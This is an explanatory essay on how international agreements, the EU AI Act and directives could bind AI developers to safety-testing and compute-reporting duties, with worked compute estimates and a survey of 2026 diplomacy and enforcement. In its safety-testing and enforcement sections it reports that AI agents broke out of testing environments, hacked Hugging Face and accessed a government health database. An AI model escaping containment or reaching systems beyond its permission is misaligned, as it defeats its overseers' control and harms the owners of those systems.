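# How international agreements can bind AI developers to safety-testing and compute-reporting duties

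## What a binding duty on an AI developer consists of

International agreements bind states, but the work that an agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) would regulate happens inside a small number of companies. These companies, called developers, train AI models and decide how large to make them, how to test them and when to release them. Governments and researchers have proposed that developers be required to check their models for dangerous behaviour (safety testing) and declare the amount of calculation used to train them (compute reporting). An agreement can contain both duties in full and still leave every developer free to ignore them, depending on the legal steps between the agreement and the company.

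### From "each Party shall" to a penalty

A hypothetical treaty clause reads, "Each Party shall require developers to report any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP." A FLOP is a floating-point operation, one arithmetic step on real numbers. The 10²⁶ figure is a compute threshold, the amount of training compute above which the duty applies. A Party is a state or organisation that has consented to the treaty and for which the treaty is in force. States normally consent by ratification, a formal act that follows signature.

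The clause places the duty on the Party. A state that ratifies the treaty promises the other Parties that it will make developers report. Under the law of treaties, an agreement in force binds the parties to it, and a company is not one of them. A developer that doesn't report therefore breaches nothing until some state's law requires the report. If the state never enacts that law, it is in breach, and the other Parties can protest or use whatever dispute procedure the treaty provides, but they cannot fine the company.

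An international agreement comes to bind a developer through several steps. States conclude and ratify the agreement, and a legislature then passes a law that names developers and specifies what they must do. Developers have no duty until that law is passed. The law also appoints a regulator to receive the reports, gives it power to check them, and sets a penalty that the regulator or a court can impose. If any step fails, the duty exists only on paper. A state can ratify the agreement but never legislate, or it can pass a law but leave the regulator without anyone able to read a test report, or set a maximum fine that a large company would barely notice.

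Testing can also happen without a chain of legal obligation. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that Britain's AI Security Institute evaluates models before release by agreement with developers, without a statutory mandate. A developer that declines breaks no law, so in that sense the testing is not a duty.

### How treaties and EU acts enter national law

Countries differ in the steps they need to turn a treaty into national law. In a monist system, such as Switzerland's, a ratified treaty is part of national law without further legislation. A passenger whose airline loses a suitcase can therefore rely in a Swiss court on the Montreal Convention, the 1999 treaty on airline liability. In a dualist system, such as Britain's, a ratified treaty has no force in national law until the legislature acts. The same passenger in London relies on an Act of Parliament,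 the Carriage by Air Act 1961, which contains the convention's rules.

The United States doesn't fit neatly under either label. Its constitution makes treaties part of the law of the land, but its courts apply a treaty clause directly only if the clause is self-executing, meaning that it needs no implementing legislation. American courts treat the Montreal Convention's liability rules as self-executing, so the passenger in New York can sue under the treaty itself. Under many other treaties that the United States has ratified, a private person cannot sue until Congress passes implementing legislation.

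The remaining terms come mostly from European Union (EU) law. A rule is directly applicable if it becomes part of national law without a national act. The EU's ban on mobile roaming surcharges bound phone companies in every member state this way. A rule has direct effect if a person can rely on it before a national court. For example, a traveller whose flight is cancelled can sue the airline for the sum fixed in the EU's passenger-rights regulation. The two usually go together, though a directly applicable rule can be too vague for a court to enforce.

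Transposition is the making of national law to carry out a treaty duty or an EU directive. A directive sets a result and lets each state choose the form and methods. For example, Germany's legislature wrote the guarantee required by an EU directive into the German Civil Code, so a German shopper with a broken washing machine cites the Code.

### Safety testing

Safety testing has three parts, and a law has to spell out each one. Before release, the developer gives the model tasks, such as breaking into a practice computer network, to learn what it can do and whether it follows its instructions. Outside evaluators then repeat or extend those tests. They need access to more than the customer version, since a model that refuses a dangerous request in its public form may comply once someone removes the refusals. The third part is reporting serious incidents, and a workable duty includes a deadline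 for the reports and a definition of "serious".

It matters when a reporting duty begins and who receives the reports. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) recounts that in July 2026 AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) built by the American developer OpenAI broke out of their testing environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source models. A duty limited to released products could have missed the episode, because the harm occurred during testing. According to the same paper, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health statistics database. Australia would have learned nothing from a report sent only to the developer's home regulator.

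A duty to test also does not, by itself, restrict release. Unless the law forbids releasing a model that fails, a company can run every test, report alarming results and still sell the model.

### Compute reporting

Regulators have taken an interest in compute because it is practical to regulate. Ansari gives three reasons: large training runs need buildings and electricity that others can detect, states can restrict access to the chips, and the amount of calculation is quantifiable. That amount is a rough proxy for what a model can do.

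The usual estimate needs only two figures. A model consists of parameters, adjustable numbers that training sets. Its training text comes in tokens, pieces about the length of a short word. For each token, the model's prediction uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much, another 4 FLOP. Hence:

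training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For a model with one trillion parameters and 50 trillion training tokens, the calculation is 6 × (10¹²) × (5 × 10¹³) = 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The formula assumes that every parameter is used for every token. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time, and for those models only the active parameters should be counted. The formula also leaves out abandoned runs and any training after the main run. A law that refers to "training compute" without defining it lets the developer decide what to count. Ansari lists other ways to stay under a threshold: training a small model on the outputs of a large one (distillation), adapting an existing model (fine-tuning), or splitting a run between sites that report separately.

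Chip use in the data centre gives a second estimate of the run's total compute. Suppose each chip can perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and achieves 40 per cent of that in practice. The run then takes 7.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 208 million chip-hours, and 100,000 chips finish it in 87 days. Cloud companies already record chip-hours and chip types for billing, and Ansari rates monitoring based on these records as deployable today. A regulator with both estimates could compare them. The check fails where the developer owns its chips or spreads the work over several cloud companies.

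It also matters when a developer must report. The EU AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP, and this run would pass that threshold on about the third day, with one thirtieth of the work done. If the developer had to report then, the regulator would know about the run some twelve weeks before training ended, rather than learning of it only at the model's release.

The recipient of the reports can be a national regulator, an EU body or an international one, and in each case the hard part is knowing whether the reported figure is true. Ansari finds that the EU, American and British approaches have all relied on self-reported numbers, with no independent technical way to verify them. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, makes a similar complaint about the AI Act and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about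 compute and test results. Ansari counts the American executive order of October 2023, which required reports from developers and cloud companies, as proof that such reporting is administratively possible. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than fifteen months after it was issued, and nobody tested whether reports would be accurate if a company was determined to evade.

### One developer in five jurisdictions

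Suppose an AI developer is an American corporation that trains a model using 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a data centre in a Gulf state and sells access to the model in the EU, Britain and Japan.

Each of these places has a different kind of power over the developer. The United States can regulate it as an American company wherever it operates. The Gulf state controls the land where the chips are located and could demand the electricity and chip-hour records, though it may never see a safety test. The EU, Britain and Japan can attach conditions to sales in their markets, but by then the developer has already trained the model and paid for the training. An agreement that includes only some of the five will cover only part of this developer's business.

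Four questions bring out how any legal route would treat it:

- Whom does the rule address?
- What national act does it still need?
- Who receives the report?
- Who can punish a breach?

The invented clause on training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP addresses states. Each Party whose courts cannot apply treaties directly needs to pass a law to give it effect. The other Parties probably do too, because a court can hardly apply a clause that instructs a state to legislate. The developer reports to whichever authority the national law names, and only that state's regulator or courts can punish a violation. If the Gulf state ratifies and the United States does not, the developer may have to report in the Gulf state but not at home.

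### The Call of September 2026 and what followed

No agreement in force imposes safety-testing and compute-reporting duties on AI developers worldwide. The EU AI Act imposes them for the EU market. GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026) calls the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI the first binding international treaty on the subject. The convention binds the states that ratify it, and its negotiators agreed to exemptions for the private sector.

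The nearest thing to a worldwide demand is a political statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, published on 21 September 2026 by Alexander Stubb, President of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, Prime Minister of Norway. Frontier models are the most capable ones of their time. The call asks companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. It asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks members of the United Nations (UN) to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross "capability thresholds". It does not ask for compute reporting.

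Twenty-two leaders signed at first, from 20 states and the European Commission. The states included Germany, Spain, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and Türkiye. The United States, China, Britain, France and Japan were not among the initial signatories. The hypothetical developer's home state and two of its three markets did not sign, but Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, two possible hosts for its data centre, did. The signatures have little legal effect. The Call is not binding, specifies no technical thresholds and creates no testing regime (Hindustan Times, 2026).

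The United States refused within a day. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. When the Security Council discussed frontier AI on 23 September, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned against a drift towards "global governance". The Center on International Cooperation also records a narrow US–China deal that autumn on AI incidents.

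France, absent from the September list, issued its own declaration on 9 November, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). A day later, the Dutch government published a text with the same opening words under diplomatic statements, titled *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), President Macron said 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed, and argued that accepting the text's principles should be a condition of market access. That condition would give the text some force against companies, but each market would have to write it into law.

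Macron was addressing a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November, where UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to begin discussing a multilateral framework. His list included common approaches to testing, transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models, but, like the September Call, it left out compute reporting. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted the framework within a year. He leaves office at the end of December. According to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*, the summit aimed to find common principles that states could adapt to their own systems, not to produce a treaty or binding rules.

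Governments disagree even about where to negotiate. Late in November a UN General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft resolution on the UN's role in AI governance by 79 votes to 57. China, India and Brazil voted in favour (72news.ru, *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте*, 2026), while the United States and the EU objected (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026). A final vote was due in December. The EU and China may therefore both favour international rules but disagree about the forum.

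Canada has pressed for a different institution, a "technology stability board" modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system and makes recommendations. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in September that the board would evaluate models before release, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026) reports that on 3 December he called the matter urgent but did not say whether the board would be created. If the board could only make recommendations, developers' duties would still depend on national law.

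The EU sees an opening in American politics. Uuk relays a Financial Times report that it has renewed its push for a global AI pact since the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections. The European Commission is working through the UN and the G7 and G20 groups of large economies, and its president, Ursula von der Leyen, concedes that a pact will take time. It may take longer than she suggests, because although the new majority can pass laws if it overcomes a veto, the president negotiates treaties, and Trump's term runs to January 2029. As of early December 2026, no negotiation of a binding treaty on these duties appears to have begun.

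In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil-rights group in Berlin, argues that a worldwide agreement would take years while the companies carried on, and that the EU and the United States could hold them to account now by enforcing existing laws. He has a point about Europe, where the Commission has used the AI Act to question OpenAI and the American developer Anthropic about recent incidents. But his remedy requires a state to have a suitable law and be willing to use it, and the hypothetical developer's home government has shown little such willingness.

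## Regulations that apply without national legislation

The European Union can use a regulation to impose a duty on companies in all 27 member states without any national parliament passing a law. Under the second paragraph of Article 288 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), a regulation has general application and is "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States".

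A regulation has general application, so it covers every company that fits its description without naming it. It also binds in its entirety, so a government cannot keep a reporting duty and drop a testing duty, or choose its own wording as it could under a directive. Direct applicability even limits how states may copy a regulation into national law. In *Variola* (1973), the EU's Court of Justice held that states may not re-enact a regulation in a way that hides its European origin, because national judges might then read it as an ordinary national law.

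### The national consent behind a regulation

National parliaments don't vote on individual EU regulations, but every member state has consented to the system that produces them. Irish voters amended their constitution in 1972 to allow membership, and the Irish parliament then passed the European Communities Act 1972, which made existing and future European acts part of Irish law. Although Ireland is a dualist state, a regulation adopted today needs no new Irish statute because the consent given in 1972 still covers it.

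The AI Act rests mainly on Article 114 TFEU, the power to harmonise national rules for the EU's internal market. Such a law needs a majority in the European Parliament and the support of at least 15 of the 27 national governments in the Council, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. A government that votes against the regulation still has to apply it if it passes, whereas an ordinary treaty binds only the states that ratify it.

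A later national law cannot override a European regulation. The Court of Justice ruled in *Costa v ENEL* (1964) that European law takes precedence over national law, a principle called primacy, and in *Simmenthal* (1978) that every national judge must set aside a conflicting national law without waiting for parliament to repeal it. If a member state exempted a local AI company from a regulation's incident-reporting duty, a judge there would have to disregard the exemption.

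The EU treaties contain no article on the primacy of EU law, only an attached declaration that recalls the Court of Justice's case law, and some national constitutional courts accept primacy only within limits. In disputes that did not concern product rules, Germany's constitutional court refused in 2020 to follow a Court of Justice ruling on central-bank bond purchases, and Poland's rejected parts of the doctrine in 2021 in a case about its judiciary.

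The Court of Justice also keeps the interpretation of regulations uniform. A national court that is unsure what a regulation means can ask the Court for a binding ruling, and a court of last resort normally must. If a government obstructs a regulation, the Commission can sue it before the Court, which can order the state to pay penalties until it complies. Parties to most treaties have no comparable way to force one another to meet their obligations.

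### From adoption to the first duty

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. According to European Sources Online, the Parliament and the Council reached an informal agreement on 9 December 2023, approved the text on 13 March and 21 May 2024 respectively, and signed it on 13 June. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July and entered into force 20 days later, on 1 August, according to KAN's *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal*.

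The EU AI Act's chapters apply in stages, so its entry into force did not yet oblige developers to do anything. The chapter on general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models able to do a wide range of tasks, began to apply on 2 August 2025. From that day, the same text bound companies selling such models in Portugal, Poland and Finland, whether or not those governments had prepared for it. The Commission's power to enforce the chapter started on 2 August 2026. Companies with models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make them comply.

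An EU regulation avoids 27 national procedures, each of which could be delayed. The AI Act still took more than four years from the proposal to the first duty on model developers. OpenAI released ChatGPT halfway between the proposal and the signing, and the negotiators had to add rules on general-purpose models to a draft that had none.

### Reporting the training run

The hypothetical American developer trains its model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a Gulf state and sells access to it in the EU. Those sales make it a "provider" under the Act, and it must appoint a representative in the EU. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10²³ FLOP. Training this model took 3,000 times that amount.

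Stricter duties apply to models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause across the EU. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 51*, presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", and so belongs in the stricter class, once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Under recital 111 of the Act, cumulative compute includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data as well as the main run, which closes one of the gaps left by referring only to training compute. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact, so a developer can't be sure of avoiding the stricter duties by distilling a large model into a small one. The threshold is under review.

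Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the condition or "it becomes known that it will be met". The hypothetical run passes the threshold on about day three, so counting from then, the notice is due by about day 17, ten weeks before training ends. But a company that has reserved 100,000 chips for three months already knows how large the run will be. Recital 112 makes the same point about advance planning, and on that reading the notice could be due before training starts.

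The chapter's weak point is that it covers models placed on the EU market, so a developer could claim during training that it had not yet decided to sell there.

The notice must contain the information needed to show that the model meets the condition, in this case a compute figure. The developer may argue in the same notice that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the stricter duties apply. If the developer sends no notice, the Commission can still designate the model if it learns of it some other way. The Commission must also publish a list of the models in the stricter class.

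### Documentation, testing and incidents

Developers must record more detailed compute figures in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires them to document how they trained and tested the model, with the results, and to keep this information up to date. Prighter's *Annex XI* lists the required contents, which include the number of floating-point operations, the training time, the number of data points and the model's parameters.

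With those entries, the regulator can redo the usual estimate from parameters and training tokens. If the hypothetical developer's file gives the true figures for both but declares only 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the threshold, the estimate will not match the declared figure. The check only tests whether the figures are consistent, so a developer could pass it by falsifying them consistently. The Commission may also set methods for measuring compute so that companies' figures can be compared and verified.

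The developer keeps this documentation ready and submits it only if the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models, requests it.

The testing duties come from Article 55, which applies only to models with systemic risk. According to the text reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, the developer must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise during development, and report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The last duty, according to the news site Arab48, is to protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

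Article 55 does not require testing by outsiders, and nothing in the Act requires a licence before release.

| What the developer produces | When it hands it over | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the model meets the compute threshold | Unasked, within two weeks | Commission |
| Report of a serious incident | Unasked, without undue delay | AI Office, sometimes national authorities |
| Summary of the training content | Unasked, by publishing it | The public |
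| Information on capabilities and limits | As companies need it to build on the model | Those companies |
| Technical documentation, with compute figures and test results | On request | AI Office |
| Access to the model for an evaluation | On request | Commission or its experts |

The regulator therefore learns early that a large model is coming, but under the Act alone it may not see any test results until it asks for them.

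### The code of practice

Phrases such as "state of the art" and "without undue delay" are vague, so independent experts wrote a code of practice to fill in the detail, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Its safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Deadlines for the first report of a serious incident range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to a person's health. The chapter also provides for independent external evaluators in most cases, and for a report on the model's risks that normally reaches the AI Office by the time the model goes on sale. A company that signs the code therefore submits test results unasked, although the table lists them as due only on request.

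Signing is voluntary, but the Commission and the member states have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral are on the Commission's list of signatories, Arab48 reports, while Meta declined to sign when the code came out. A company cannot be fined merely for not signing, but it must still meet every duty in the Act and show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance" under Article 53.

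### Who can punish a breach

Article 88 of the Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. The law firm Orrick (2024) calls this an important exception, since national market surveillance authorities handle most other cases under the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a national authority that needs a developer's documentation can ask the AI Office to request it. Central enforcement spares the developer 27 parallel investigations and prevents a member state from attracting AI companies with lenient supervision.

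The AI Office prefers to begin informally. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls technical compliance dialogues a "first tool of choice". The AI Office's mildest formal power is to request information under Article 91. If documents are not enough, it can evaluate the model. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows it to appoint independent experts and to access the model through its source code or an API, the connection that customers' software uses.

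This power provides some of the outside testing that Article 55 omits, but only when the Commission chooses to use it. It helps less with compute, because tests on a finished model do not reliably show how much calculation went into it. Articles 91 to 93 also do not let the Commission enter a data centre, so it has to judge the developer's compute figures from documents.

If the Commission finds a problem, it can use Article 93 to require the developer to comply, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also impose fines under Article 101 of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the hypothetical developer had a turnover of €20 billion, its maximum fine would be €600 million. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

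The developer also has the right to receive the Commission's preliminary findings and to be heard before the Commission imposes a fine, under the procedure reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 12 (Art. 99 — 101)*. The Court of Justice has unlimited jurisdiction to review the fine and can cancel, reduce or increase it. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* confirms that every Commission decision under the Act is open to judicial review.

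Private parties have a smaller role. A company that builds products on the developer's model can complain to the AI Office. It is less clear whether the company could sue the developer in a national court. In *Muñoz* (2002), the Court of Justice held that a grape grower could sue a competitor for breaking an EU regulation on quality standards. But Article 55 is vaguer than those standards, and a defendant could also argue that the Commission's exclusive powers rule out private suits.

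### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission first used its new powers within a month, but sources differ on the date. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to Monday 24 August. His firm represents developers before the AI Office, so he was in a position to know. An article on the legal site Mondaq gives 29 August.

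The first requests cannot have been sent on 29 August, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that a Commission spokesman had confirmed requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The 29 August date may come from a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, which *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (The Star, 2026) places on the following weekend. The same article reports that the Commission confirmed the requests in a statement on 1 September. The 24 August date rests on Mätzler's account.

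The legal form of the letters is also easy to misread. Mätzler notes that they were titled "Simple request for information". Under EU competition law, a company may leave a simple request unanswered but must answer a formal decision. Mondaq describes the same distinction in the AI Act, but for AI systems that the AI Office supervises under Article 75(1).

The Act provides for only one kind of information request to developers of general-purpose models, and it is binding. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 91*, the developer "shall supply the information requested", and the request must mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Mondaq reads Article 101 as also allowing fines for not answering, with the same ceiling of €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover.

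The Commission asked different companies for different information. According to Mondaq, one set of requests covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other covered copyright and training data, and went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a training summary nor taken part in informal dialogues. If that account is correct, the figure of 30 companies describes the copyright requests better than the safety requests. Press reports conflated the two. Mätzler adds that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions on Article 55.

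The requests come before any formal investigation and are not accusations. When Arab48 reported on 11 October, the Commission was still reviewing the replies and had not named the recipients. No fine or finding of breach appears to have followed by early December.

The Commission has nevertheless become more outspoken. After the summer's incidents with AI agents, its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters on 11 September that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers it new for the Commission to publicly mention a recall in connection with particular incidents. The incident-reporting duty also seems to have worked at least once. According to a report linked in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging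 Face hack under the Act.

A shortage of staff may limit what the AI Office can check. Virkkunen said it had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Fortune (2026) reported that the office was expanding as enforcement began. The think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommends at least 160 people for general-purpose models alone by 2030. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that a new scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports the office. Even so, a safety unit of that size would struggle to examine every large developer's replies while running its own model tests.

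### What the Act still leaves to national law

National law adds little to the duties that apply to the hypothetical developer's model, and matters mainly when a fine is collected. Under Article 299 TFEU, a state in which the Commission wants to collect a fine checks only that the decision imposing it is authentic, and then applies its ordinary rules on debt collection. National law also largely governs claims for damages and most criminal liability. The Act does not apply to military or national-security uses.

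Other parts of the Act require much more of states, which must appoint authorities, give them staff and powers, and set penalties for many breaches involving AI systems, the products built on models. Several states were late in doing this. The recitals of EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, list delays in setting up national governance among the reasons for easing its application. Most rules on high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants, now start in December 2027 instead of August 2026.

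The chapter on general-purpose models, which the Commission enforces, began to apply on time. The comparison with nationally enforced provisions suggests that a regulation avoids national delay only where it also avoids national enforcement. But national governments were not the only cause of delay, since the technical standards for high-risk systems were also late.

### Directly applicable rules outside the EU

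The Organisation for the Harmonisation of Business Law in Africa (OHADA) has 17 member states, mostly French-speaking countries in West and Central Africa. Article 10 of its treaty makes its "uniform acts" directly applicable and lets them override earlier and later national laws. A company in Senegal and one in Cameroon can both rely on the same uniform act on company law without a national statute to implement it. A common court in Abidjan hears final appeals.

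OHADA's Council of Ministers adopts uniform acts by unanimous vote of the states present and voting, so a government that attends can block a rule it dislikes. Under the treaty, a uniform act can define an offence, such as presenting false accounts, but each national legislature must set the sentence, and several took years to do so. An AI duty built on this model could bind developers immediately but lack a criminal penalty in some countries.

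The Andean Community (Bolivia, Colombia, Ecuador and Peru) issues "decisions" that apply directly once its official gazette publishes them, unless a decision sets a later date or requires a national act. Its Decision 486 governs patents and trademarks in all four countries, so inventors in Lima and Bogotá face the same test of what counts as new. National offices grant the patents, and the Community's court in Quito interprets the decision for national judges.

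The European Economic Area (EEA) extends the EU's internal market to Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein without giving EU institutions power to legislate for them. An EU regulation binds these states only after a joint committee adds it to the EEA Agreement. Article 7 then requires them to make it part of their law "as such", without rewriting it. Norway and Iceland are dualist, so this takes a national act, often a short one that declares the EU text to be law.

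The EFTA Court, which rules on EEA law for Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, held in *Karlsson* (2002) that the EEA Agreement does not transfer legislative power or require national courts to apply an EEA rule that the state has not yet implemented. A developer could therefore face a duty in Sweden but not yet in Norway.

The AI Act and the regulation that amended it in 2026 are both labelled "Text with EEA relevance". The label marks a text as a candidate for the EEA Agreement but does not add it. Norway's government published a draft law to carry out the Act in June 2025, but as of early December 2026 it is unconfirmed whether the joint committee has added the Act to the agreement. Without that decision and the national measures to implement it, sales in Norway alone would not bring the hypothetical developer under the Act.

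### Does this route require a union?

A sceptic could object that direct applicability works only within a union whose members have pooled their legislative power, so it offers nothing to a worldwide agreement on AI. The EEA supports this objection. Its members kept their legislative power, so the dualist ones still need a national act for each regulation, even though they have promised to copy the text word for word.

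OHADA and the Andean Community partly answer the objection. Their members did transfer power, but only in limited fields and without an elected regional parliament to pass the laws. The EU also started small, with a treaty that six states signed in 1957. That treaty already described regulations in almost the same words as Article 288, and the six states accepted it before any European union existed. A new treaty can therefore create pooled power.

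A treaty limited to AI could in principle create a council of states with power to adopt directly applicable rules on testing and compute reporting. Unanimous voting, as in OHADA, would protect each government from rules it opposed, but would also let one state block every change. The treaty would also need a court whose decisions on the rules are final and a body able to fine companies. Each member would have to consent to the treaty under its own constitution, in many cases through legislation, but only once, not for every new rule.

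The states whose participation matters most are the least likely to accept such a council. The United States, where the hypothetical developer is based, has rejected far weaker proposals. If it did not join, the council could not use American law to bind the company.

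## Directives that fix the result and leave the form to states

Governments that would refuse directly applicable rules may still accept a directive, which lets them write the laws themselves. The third paragraph of Article 288 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (EUR-Lex) makes a directive "binding, as to the result to be achieved" on each member state it addresses, but leaves national authorities the "choice of form and methods".

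A directive can leave states little choice. The EU's second directive on network and information security, NIS2, requires companies in critical sectors to send a first warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, and national parliaments cannot extend that deadline. A directive on AI could set a compute threshold and a reporting deadline just as strictly.

### From adoption to a fine

The EU adopts most directives through the same procedure it used for the AI Act. Once a directive is in force, governments have until a fixed deadline, often about two years away, to transpose it into national law. Until then they may keep their old law, but the Court of Justice held in *Inter-Environnement Wallonie* (1997) that they must not adopt measures that would seriously compromise the result the directive requires.

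In each state, a ministry drafts a law, parliament passes it, and the law names an authority and sets penalties. If existing law already achieves the result, the state needs no new one. Either way, the government must notify the Commission by sending the national texts and showing which provision carries out which article of the directive.

If a government doesn't notify the Commission of the laws that implement a directive, the Commission opens infringement proceedings. It sends a letter of formal notice, normally with two months to reply, then a reasoned opinion with another two months, and can then take the state to the Court of Justice. The letters often prompt governments to notify their laws. According to the European Commission's *July infringements package* (2026), 20 states received letters in January 2026 about a directive on transport technology, and half of them had done so by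 July.

Until 2009 the Court could fine a state only if the state ignored a first judgment and the Commission sued again. EIPA's *Sharpening the Teeth of the Infringement Procedure* explains that the Lisbon Treaty added Article 260(3) TFEU to deal with persistent late transposition. The article lets the Commission request a lump sum, a recurring penalty or both in the first lawsuit. The Court cannot exceed the amount the Commission requests. De Bandt's *The Court of Justice imposes a financial penalty on Belgium* reports that the Court first used the power in July 2019, against Belgium, almost ten years after the treaty took effect.

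The faster procedure for fines applies to states that notify no law or a law that leaves gaps. If a state notifies a complete law that misapplies the directive, the older procedure still applies, which requires two judgments before any fine.

The fines for carrying out a directive late are small for a government. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) lists fines from 2025, including €34 million for Germany over a directive protecting whistleblowers, or about 40 cents per inhabitant. Spain had to pay €6.8 million over a directive on work-life balance, plus €19,700 a day, or about €7.2 million a year. Companies that escaped a duty during the delay pay no part of these fines.

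Cases at the Court of Justice of the European Union also take time. Ireland had until December 2020 to transpose the EU's telecoms code. The Commission brought *European Commission v Ireland* (2024) in July 2022, and the Court ruled in March 2024, more than three years after the deadline.

### Minimum and maximum harmonisation

Under a minimum harmonisation directive, states may adopt stricter rules than the directive requires, but not more lenient ones. The EU's directive on platform work, which covers people who find jobs through apps such as Uber, is one example. Maximum harmonisation rules out both stricter and more lenient rules, except where the directive allows them.

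Suppose a directive sets a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. With minimum harmonisation, a state could lower the threshold to 10²⁵ and cover more developers. With maximum harmonisation it could not, so a developer training a model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would know that no member state could require a report under those rules. Many directives combine the two, fixing some rules and letting states vary others.

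### What a directive can do in a state that is late

The Court of Justice has often ruled on what a person can get from a directive that a state has failed to transpose. This depends mainly on whether the person's opponent is the state or a private party.

In *Van Duyn* (1974), Britain had refused entry to a Dutch woman who was coming to work for the Church of Scientology. A directive required such refusals to be based on the person's own conduct. The Court held that she could rely on this clause in a British court because it was clear and unconditional, but she still lost because her association with the organisation could count as conduct. In *Ratti* (1979), the head of an Italian firm labelled solvents and varnishes as two directives required, and Italy prosecuted him under its older rules. Italy could not punish him over the solvents because it had missed the deadline for implementing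 that directive. It could still apply its old law to the varnishes because the deadline for the varnish directive had not yet passed.

The reasoning in *Ratti* is that a state should not profit from its own failure to legislate. A private company is not responsible for that failure, and in *Marshall* (1986) the Court held that a directive cannot by itself impose obligations on an individual. Helen Marshall, a dietician dismissed for passing the retirement age her employer applied to women, won only because the employer was a public health authority. In *Faccini Dori* (1994), the Court refused to let a consumer rely on a directive against a private seller. Paola Faccini Dori had signed up at Milan's central station for an English correspondence course and then tried to cancel. The directive gave consumers at least seven days to do so, but Italy had not transposed it.

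In *Kolpinghuis* (1987), Dutch prosecutors charged a café business with stocking "mineral water" that was carbonated tap water, and relied partly on a directive that the Netherlands had not transposed. The Court held that a state, and therefore a regulator, cannot use such a directive against a private party.

Until a state transposes a directive on AI, developers have no duties under it in that state. If a state missed the transposition deadline and a developer refused to give the state's regulator a compute figure, the regulator could not fine the developer on the basis of the directive. A state-owned developer might be an exception, because a private person could rely on a clear provision against it, as Marshall did against the health authority.

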